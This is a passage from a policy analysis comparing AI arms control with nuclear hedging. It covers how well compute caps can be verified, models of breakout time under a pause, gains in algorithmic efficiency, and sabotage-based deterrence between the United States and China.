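| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, combat aircraft | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
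| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so Washington wanted extensive inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and building larger, visibly different rockets for space. American intelligence could tell them apart, so Washington stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

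Satellites became harder to control as their uses grew. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much information.

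Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but inspectors at a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. They expect AI to fall into it, but this is a forecast, because AI is not one of their 24 technologies. They left out components and means of production, although in a quick separate coding they rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They point out that states have had little reason to limit components and means of production, so the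 lack of treaties on them proves little. The dead zone contains only five cases, and the same two researchers rated both the technologies and the outcomes.

"AI" is probably too broad a category for this purpose. Autonomous drones and cyber models seem to belong in the dead zone because they combine AI with technologies already there. A cap on training is different because it would limit the amount of computing, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a training run was military, just as they did not have to prove what Iran's explosive systems were for under Section T of the 2015 deal. But they would still enter buildings full of commercial secrets. If they could measure the computing reliably without seeing those secrets, a cap would be closer to the old naval treaties than to a ban on cyber weapons.

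For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. A rule against attacking hospitals' computers, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But other states could respond only after the damage was done.

New technology can also make it easier for a state to prove a peaceful purpose. In earlier work on 3D printing in nuclear programs, Volpe argued that an innovation increases suspicion when it makes civilian and military investments look alike, and reduces it when it gives a peaceful state a way to distinguish itself. Light-water reactors, the type in most nuclear power stations, had reduced suspicion. 3D printers could do either, because outsiders cannot tell from the machine what a factory is making, but its digital records might document peaceful use.

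An AI equivalent might be a chip that runs finished models well but trains new ones badly. A state that bought only such chips would give up some latent capability in a way others could check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses hope that designers will produce chips like this, but reports that not all of today's specialised chips are limited enough.

### AI inputs compared with fissile material

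Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, since they are scarce and inspectors can count them. But chips can be reused after a training run, unlike the plutonium consumed in a bomb. Analysts therefore cannot calculate how many weapons a stock of chips would produce, as they could for Iran's uranium.

Chips also age much faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas a leading AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years. This matters most to a state that wants to stay near the frontier, which has to keep buying new chips. A state that wants to be able to exceed a fixed cap can rely on older chips, because a chip that still works carries out as many operations as it did when new.

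Data centers are quicker to build than most nuclear plants. According to figures Finke cites from Epoch AI, a research organisation, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12. Japan has been building its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho since 1993. If foreign suppliers will sell it the chips, a country without a data center might therefore be closer to a large training run than a country without a reprocessing plant is to a bomb.

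Trained models have no nuclear counterpart, because anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that developers had posted more than 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face. The draft superintelligence treaty estimates that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, whereas an inspector who found one copy of a model could not tell from it how many others existed.

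Open models, whose weights are published, are usually somewhat behind the best private ones. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, so this gap is also a rough estimate of how far open models trail the frontier, though a lab may leave its best work unpublished. Open models increase the latent capability of every state that has the hardware and staff to use them, so they give none of those states much advantage over the others.

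Nuclear and AI programs both need skilled staff, but most frontier AI specialists work for companies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list private leadership as one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which governments developed. They also say that AI advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters, but this is truer of new methods than of the largest models.

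A government can count company staff towards its latent capability only if they would do the restricted work when asked, which is uncertain. Japanese power companies own most of Japan's plutonium, and the state could seize whatever is in the country, but it could not seize the experience of engineers who resigned or moved abroad.

An AI program would have no equivalent of a nuclear test to mark its completion. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, yet some senior American officials still doubted that the test had happened. The essay predicts no comparable signal from the first AI to surpass people in every field, and suggests that it might be recognised only gradually. A training cap sets an exact limit, but often only the operator would know when a run had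 exceeded it.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because a state can have nuclear weapons without an acknowledged test, as Israel does. The more important difference is in what inspectors can measure beforehand. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This is true of a model's capabilities, but inspectors can still measure chips and electricity.

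### Who already uses these terms?

Very little has been written about AI latency as a national posture. The clearest proposal comes from Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*. They want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" AI system quickly if it loses access to the best foreign ones, and they take Japan as their nuclear model. Willing countries would adapt open models, share computing and data, train specialists, and practise switching between suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions.

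The plan is latency in a fairly exact sense, but no rule forbids the capability it would produce. It also doesn't rely on ambiguity, since its main purpose is to replace AI that Europe has lost access to. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare it to surge capacity, the ability of factories to increase production in wartime, and that comparison fits better than nuclear hedging.

Others use "hedging" differently. In Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, it means using AI from several countries so that no single supplier can cut a state off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI and need only "enough capacity". AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is closer to the nuclear meaning. It warns that one side's reasonable hedging may look like aggression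 to another, but it does not describe a state that deliberately stops short of a limit. "AI threshold state" does not seem to be an established term.

The debate about China is mostly over whether it is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing prioritizes long-term development. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese companies mostly compete along other lines, though it names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that China is pursuing frontier research and wide industrial use together because each supports the other. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI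 Through Self-Improvement* reports Chinese interest in AI that improves itself, but judges that China is not close to building it.

Heavy investment in industrial AI fits both views, so it does little to settle the argument, just as surplus enrichment rarely distinguishes a nuclear hedger from a state pursuing a weapon. Neither view describes hedging in the nuclear sense, because China is not stopping short of an agreed limit and most of its labs publish their models. China may still be acquiring a large latent capability as a by-product of its industrial policy, as Japan did with plutonium.

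Chatham House describes Israel's AI strategy as openly security-minded, with investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare. That investment brings Israel closer to autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence that Israel is hiding its progress or has put off a decision to build them, even though its nuclear history might make it seem a natural candidate among smaller powers for an ambiguous AI program.

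## How long would an AI breakout take?

No agreement freezes frontier AI today, so any estimate of breakout time has to assume one. The usual model is Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project presents in *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they would do this by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

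*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, starts from Plan A. The two countries agree in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, they declare their computing capacity, inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centers. Gan asks how long a country that secretly resumed development would take to catch up with a rival that was still complying.

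In the worked example in Gan's paper, the pause lasts 36 months instead of the five years in Plan A, and it begins earlier, when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

### Research and copying

In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods from the leader. Suppose its own research adds a units of capability a month, the gap to the leader is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. The follower's speed is then a + δG. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

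T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. For a follower that is six months behind and gets about 80 percent of its progress from diffusion, T is 12 months. It takes twice as long as the original lag because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower that did all its own research at the same initial speed would need only six months. A country that relies heavily on copying is therefore further from a breakout than its lag suggests.

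This formula treats the follower's research speed as constant. In the full model, research gets faster as AI improves and compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year at a given level of AI. An agreement to pause freezes capability in both countries, but they keep installing chips for customers and safety research, so a country that cheats later in the pause has more chips to use.

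| Month of the pause | Compute relative to the start | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed to deter cheating (expected findings a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 |

Over 24 months, compute grows sixteenfold, but catch-up time falls by only about half, partly because of the square root and partly because diffusion does not depend on the follower's compute.

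### How much monitoring is enough?

The response window is the catch-up time minus however long the complying country needs to restart its own program. Gan sets that delay at zero in the main example. To find out when an agreement would stop being worthwhile, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. A country caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught within the window, cheating does not pay when

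p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 0.32. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same chance, as the last column of the table shows.

Cost also limits monitoring, because each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and will not spend more than that on it. At the cost Gan assumes, that buys at most 0.0556 findings a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, after which monitoring could still deter cheating but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

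A 32 percent chance of detection is a low standard. It makes cheating no better than complying on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Under Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country would accept even on the first day. A government that regarded a successful breakout as a catastrophe would probably not consider 18.9 months a safe duration.

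It is also debatable whether the window should end when the follower catches up. In Gan's example, a leader that noticed nothing for all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster. Catching up is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance in a military crisis.

The window for responding to a dangerous model may close earlier than Gan assumes. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a state has trained it, other states could not verify that every copy had been deleted. They would have to respond before training finished or monitor much smaller groups of chips.

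### Where the numbers come from

Several of Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. It put the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argued that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

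The 12 months at the start of the pause is an assumption, because Gan set the rate of diffusion so that a follower six months behind would take that long. The decline from 12 months is a result of the model and follows from the growth in compute.

The same source supplied an 18-month "takeoff", the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. It also gave a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed and a 40 percent chance under regulation. The AI Futures Project offered these three figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan chose the rate of compute growth, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says the results depend on those choices and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

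Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The complying country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control after a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
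| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

The 31.8 months is close to the maximum the example allows. After that, the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. At the start of the pause, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months. If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, so Gan has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If it is six months of full-speed progress,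 no agreement is supportable at the baseline cost, but if it is 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

The assumption about risk may matter most. In the main example, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries comply and 40 percent if they race. But in the part of the model built on the AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure, the chances are 2.3 percent for a full 36-month pause and 80 percent for a race. With these numbers, racing is so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. A government that was more afraid of AI would have more to gain from an agreement but more trouble deterring a rival from breaking it.

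Gan's model also assumes that the cheating country can use all of its compute. That assumption fits a state that resumes development in its declared data centers, the equivalent of a nuclear breakout, though inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. A state that tried the equivalent of sneakout would have to use hidden chips, and would probably have far fewer of them. It might take much longer than 12 months, but inspectors would also have less to see. The AI Futures Project has modelled such covert projects, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" and differing intuitions within the team.

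### Construction time and notice

A state without enough computing capacity has to build it first. Finke uses construction times to decide how much notice a state should have to give before leaving an agreement that caps training compute. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement, once far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center for them. The members must be free to resume development before that country can overtake them.

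The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. If they had to give a year's notice, they could still be bound for eight months after an outsider's data center was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. The NPT, however, requires only ninety days.

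*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, instead requires 12 months' notice before a member withdraws. Its drafters worry more about members that leave in order to race. During that time, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. After it leaves, the remaining members could still take "protective actions" against it if there was credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

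Finke's period suits an agreement threatened mainly by an outsider, while the draft treaty's suits one threatened mainly by a member that leaves. A member leaving seems the greater danger for an agreement between the United States and China, which already have most of the world's AI data centers. Neither would need to build anything before breaking out, so construction time would delay latecomers but not the two countries best able to cheat.

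Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in compute, and that construction does not get faster. He notes that construction could speed up if the smallest data center the agreement restricts became easier to build. That could happen if negotiators had to keep lowering the cap because developers were learning to train equally capable models with less compute.

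### The same system with less computing

Suppose an agreement freezes the frontier at a system that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then two years later training an equally capable system takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If they become six times as efficient every year, it takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 1.4 × 10²⁵.

Barnett cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The next table applies both ends of that range and shows when the run would fit under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴.

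| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until the run fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |

After two years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 400. The original run would take about eight weeks on 100,000 H100s running near their full speed. Two years later, repeating it in eight weeks would take about 11,000 chips at the lowest rate, 2,800 at sixfold a year, and fewer than 30 at the highest. Inspectors could hardly miss the large data center needed for 11,000 chips, but fewer than 30 would fit in an ordinary server room.

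Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the low estimate that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together, these gains would reduce the cost of a given system about fifteenfold in two years.

The range is so wide partly because nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers have to compare how much computing different models needed to reach the same ability, and there is no agreed scale of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a scale that gives each model a single number, combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Their method resembles the exam-marking technique that Smith and Spaniel used to rate countries' nuclear proficiency. Their estimates of efficiency gains were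 higher than earlier ones, though they considered the results broadly consistent. A single number is a crude summary, since some models are better at code and others at images, and a developer may have greatly reduced the computing needed for one skill but not for the rest.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to progress during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as models get larger. One was the move from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. By the study's extrapolation, these changes made up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so some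 of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from using more compute.

If that is right, a cap on training runs would also slow measured progress in algorithms, and a small hidden cluster would benefit less from past discoveries than the table implies. But the evidence is extrapolated and ends in 2023, so it does not show that progress would stop under a cap.

The decline in Gan's model doesn't include these efficiency gains. In the model, both countries stop capability research while they comply, and the window shrinks only because they have more compute. If researchers kept finding better algorithms during the pause, a cheating country could use them too, and the window would shrink faster than Gan calculates.

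### A clock that runs during compliance

A nuclear breakout estimate changes mostly when a state's stockpile or working centrifuges change, and inspectors can check both. Enriching a kilogram of uranium to weapon grade takes about the same separative work as it did fifty years ago. Engineers can learn to build better centrifuges, as Iran's did, but a state has to build and install them before it can enrich uranium any faster.

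The estimated time to an AI breakout can shrink even while every country complies with an agreement. Chips installed to serve customers make a later breakout faster, and algorithms published anywhere reduce the computing power it needs. Inspectors could correctly report every month that nobody had trained a forbidden model while the time available to respond fell from a year to under six months. An AI agreement would therefore need to tighten its inspections or lower its limits over time, or end before that time became too short.

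Negotiators could limit compute and research as well as training. In Gan's equations, catch-up time stays constant during a compliant pause if compute stops growing, but Plan A lets it grow. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that total compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while most software progress was on hold. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

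This measure concerns a race to superintelligence, while Gan's is the time needed to catch up with a rival that has stopped advancing. Gan also assumes a weaker effect from compute, with research speed growing as its square root, so a tenfold increase makes research only about three times faster. But both calculations imply that more compute leaves other countries less time to respond.

Plan A would address this problem by putting American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them, and by making the chips depend on regular permission messages from the rival. Forethought doubts that this would deter cheating. Even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long, and a cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before losing the data centers. The country that responded would probably lose its own data centers in return, so its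 leaders might decide to race instead.

Forethought leans towards halting hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly, because a government can build more compute later, but reducing it would mean destroying extremely valuable property. The AI Futures Project's reason for preferring hardware growth instead is that more compute lets developers use large models whose reasoning people can read, which are probably safer than smaller models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Software improvements are also more likely to leak to secret projects.

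Limits on research would address algorithms directly. Barnett thinks some limits would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, but they would be hard to verify. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but researchers might move to countries that refused to cooperate. Governments that kept inspectors out of military data centers would probably keep them out of classified research too. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them for a secret program. Inspectors would lose this advantage if AI systems could do the research themselves.

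A limit on compute growth looks easier to enforce. A handful of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett judges new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. But customers would have to do without the extra computing, and the limit would not slow research that needs little of it. Sixfold annual efficiency gains would bring the system in the example under the draft treaty's cap in three and a half years, even if nobody installed another chip.

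## Is deliberate ambiguity about AI a coherent strategy?

Nuclear hedging depends on five conditions, which even the most successful hedgers have met only in part. Other states must recognize a line, and the hedger must be able to stop short of it without losing much. The hedger must also remain able to cross the line quickly, even while it makes no move to do so. Its ambiguity must discourage more attacks than it provokes, and its government must control the people who could cross the line.

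| Condition | Where nuclear hedging meets it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A recognized line | The NPT forbids making a weapon | The treaty does not define "manufacture" |
| A stable stopping place | Japan has held separated plutonium for decades without building a bomb | Iran kept advancing until Israel attacked |
| A path that stays short | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Sweden's option became more expensive once its civilian reactors could not supply it |
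| Ambiguity that deters without provoking | Nobody has attacked Japan | Israel and the United States bombed Iran |
| Control over the actors | Governments own or license the plants | Swedish researchers ordered plutonium reports despite a directive against such work |

An AI hedger would find most of these conditions harder to meet. How much harder depends on whether states have agreed on a limit.

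### Holding back without an agreement

No agreement between the United States and China limits what AI either country may build. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so even the American term does not specify a level of capability. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

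The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 doesn't set a threshold either. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

States could still come to recognize a line without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development done by AI with full autonomy. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a developer could approach this point in small steps, none of which clearly crosses it. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. The objection is strong because two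 governments could watch the same laboratory and disagree for months about whether it had crossed the line.

It is also hard to find a stable place to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π its chance of success, D the cost of disaster if it fails, and I the fixed cost of trying. If waiting is safe, striking pays only when

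πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0

With invented values of π = 0.5 and I = 1, the prize must exceed 102 if disaster means a loss of 100, and 202 if it means a loss of 200, so a worse disaster gives a stronger reason to wait. In the paper's AI race, however, waiting does not change the likelihood of disaster, because the rival can still go ahead. The expected loss from disaster is then the same whether or not the country waits, so it does not affect the decision.

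This result assumes that one country's restraint has no effect on the other. If each would wait as long as the other did, which is what an agreement would be meant to ensure, the harm from a disaster would matter again.

Holding back might still be safe if coming second in AI matters less than the states racing to be first believe. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an AI lead would not necessarily let one state dominate another as long as nuclear deterrence holds. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find every missile submarine at once, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. They acknowledge that very rapid AI progress could change this. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the United States more resilient as an alternative to an all-out race.

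If these arguments are right, being behind is less dangerous, but restraint is still not visible to others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether China is restraining itself, has other commercial priorities, or simply cannot go faster, because they have no limit to compare its conduct with. A government that held back to gain leverage might therefore get no credit for it.

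### Staying close to an agreed limit

A state hedging on AI could comply with an agreement while working close to its limits. If the agreement capped training compute, the state could build large data centers for ordinary customers and train models just below the cap. It could also keep frontier researchers employed and prepare the code and data for a larger run. All of this could be legal, as Japan's plutonium stockpile is.

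The strategy makes more sense here. Other states recognize the line, and the hedger loses little by stopping short of it as long as the others comply. The hedger also needs little effort to stay close to a breakout. In Gan's model, the time a cheating country would need can fall even while everyone complies, because companies keep installing chips.

That helps the hedger but leaves the other members less time to respond. A cap on training can also miss some kinds of progress. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computing power when it answers questions.

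A hedger of this kind does not need to hide what it can do. Its option to resume may even deter cheating, since a country that broke the agreement would know that others could resume quickly. But if every large power prepares this way, each has to worry that another will resume first. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to act in a crisis.

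### Who controls the work?

A power company that owns plutonium can't easily turn it into a bomb, but an AI company could exceed a training cap during normal business. It could also publish a model's weights, which no government could then take back. A government is hedging only if it can stop its companies from crossing the line and can get them to cross it when it decides to.

China may find deliberate ambiguity easier than the United States does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time, whereas at least a dozen laboratories are developing frontier models in the United States. MIRI adds that governments may let companies press ahead because they fear that intervening would make them lose the race.

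The best answer is that governments can create the control they lack. In the agreement Daley imagines, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A government with such records would know what its companies were training. Without them, it might not know whether one of its companies had crossed the line. Other governments would probably doubt that it didn't know, and they would have to prepare for the worst even if they believed it.

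### An undisclosed frontier system

The AI equivalent of Israel's nuclear opacity would be to possess a frontier system and refuse to confirm it. Without an international agreement limiting AI, this wouldn't break any rule, much as Israel's arsenal doesn't violate the NPT because Israel never joined it. If an agreement capped training, the same refusal could mean concealing a violation.

Companies already keep capable models to themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, and outsiders learned what the model could do because OpenAI chose to publish them. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news. These cases don't show that a government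 could hide such a system for years, but they do show that public knowledge can lag some way behind what companies have built.

A secret system deters only if others suspect it exists. Its owner could encourage the suspicion by releasing impressive results without explaining how it got them. But unlike a bomb, which can deter while in storage, an AI system is mostly valuable when people use it. Heavy use leaves traces, such as scientific results, cyberattacks or demand for electricity. Rivals' models would also overtake a system that its owner had stopped improving. Ambiguity about a single AI system is therefore likely to last a few years at most, though a state could keep replacing the system in secret.

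Staff can also expose a program. Mordechai Vanunu, a single technician, revealed more about Dimona than eight American visits had. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends whistleblower programs and interviews for this reason, and describes them as likely to work.

Theft would damage an AI program more than a nuclear one, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model, whereas Vanunu's photographs did not give anyone a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". A state could protect a secret system by isolating it and letting fewer people use it, but it would then benefit less from the system, and the precautions might alarm rivals who noticed them.

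### Does suspicion restrain sabotage or cause it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals could start with covert interference and cyberattacks, then bomb data centers if those failed. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so an attacker has to act on suspicion.

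A simple calculation shows how much suspicion it might take. Let p be the probability that the project is a bid for dominance, s the chance that sabotage stops it, L the loss if the bid succeeds, and c the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Sabotage pays when

p × s × L > c

The numbers below are invented, with c set at 10.

| Assumption | L | s | Suspicion needed for sabotage to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
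| The winner dominates everyone, and sabotage often works | 1,000 | 0.5 | Above 2% |
| The winner dominates everyone, but sabotage seldom works | 1,000 | 0.1 | Above 10% |
| Nuclear deterrence limits what the winner can do | 50 | 0.5 | Above 40% |

In the first case, a hedger that left its rivals with a 5 percent suspicion would invite an attack. It would need to reassure them almost completely, which is the opposite of deliberate ambiguity.

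Critics of MAIM dispute all three inputs. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary of *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, L is smaller. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous AI research could turn a short lead into an insurmountable one.

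MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the AI war games that MIRI's critique describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development without stopping it. War games are weak evidence, but MIRI's doubt is reasonable because developers can restore earlier versions of a damaged model.

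The AI Frontiers article puts more emphasis on mistakes in estimating p. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and attack. It could also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. Each side might then strike first because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself and argue that MAIM would add warnings and inspections.

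Hendrycks and Khoja also write that "ambiguity can be an asset", but they mean ambiguity about when the deterring state would attack. American generals have similarly left unclear how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja want the AI projects themselves to be visible, and think an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic. A hedger that hid its AI work would add to the opacity they warn against.

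Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual threats of sabotage can be stable only if states can see each other's projects and interfere with them. Security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. A state that successfully hid a frontier system would be outside that range.

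Ambiguity could protect a state that might already have the AI system. An attacker could not be sure of destroying every copy, and the system might help the state retaliate. This resembles Fuhrmann's deterrence by doubt. But the state would first have to pass through a period when others suspected it of building the system and could still stop it, and Iran was attacked at the equivalent stage of its nuclear program.

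Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Assurance requires a state to show others something, which is difficult mostly for reasons unrelated to hiding a violation.

### The cost of openness

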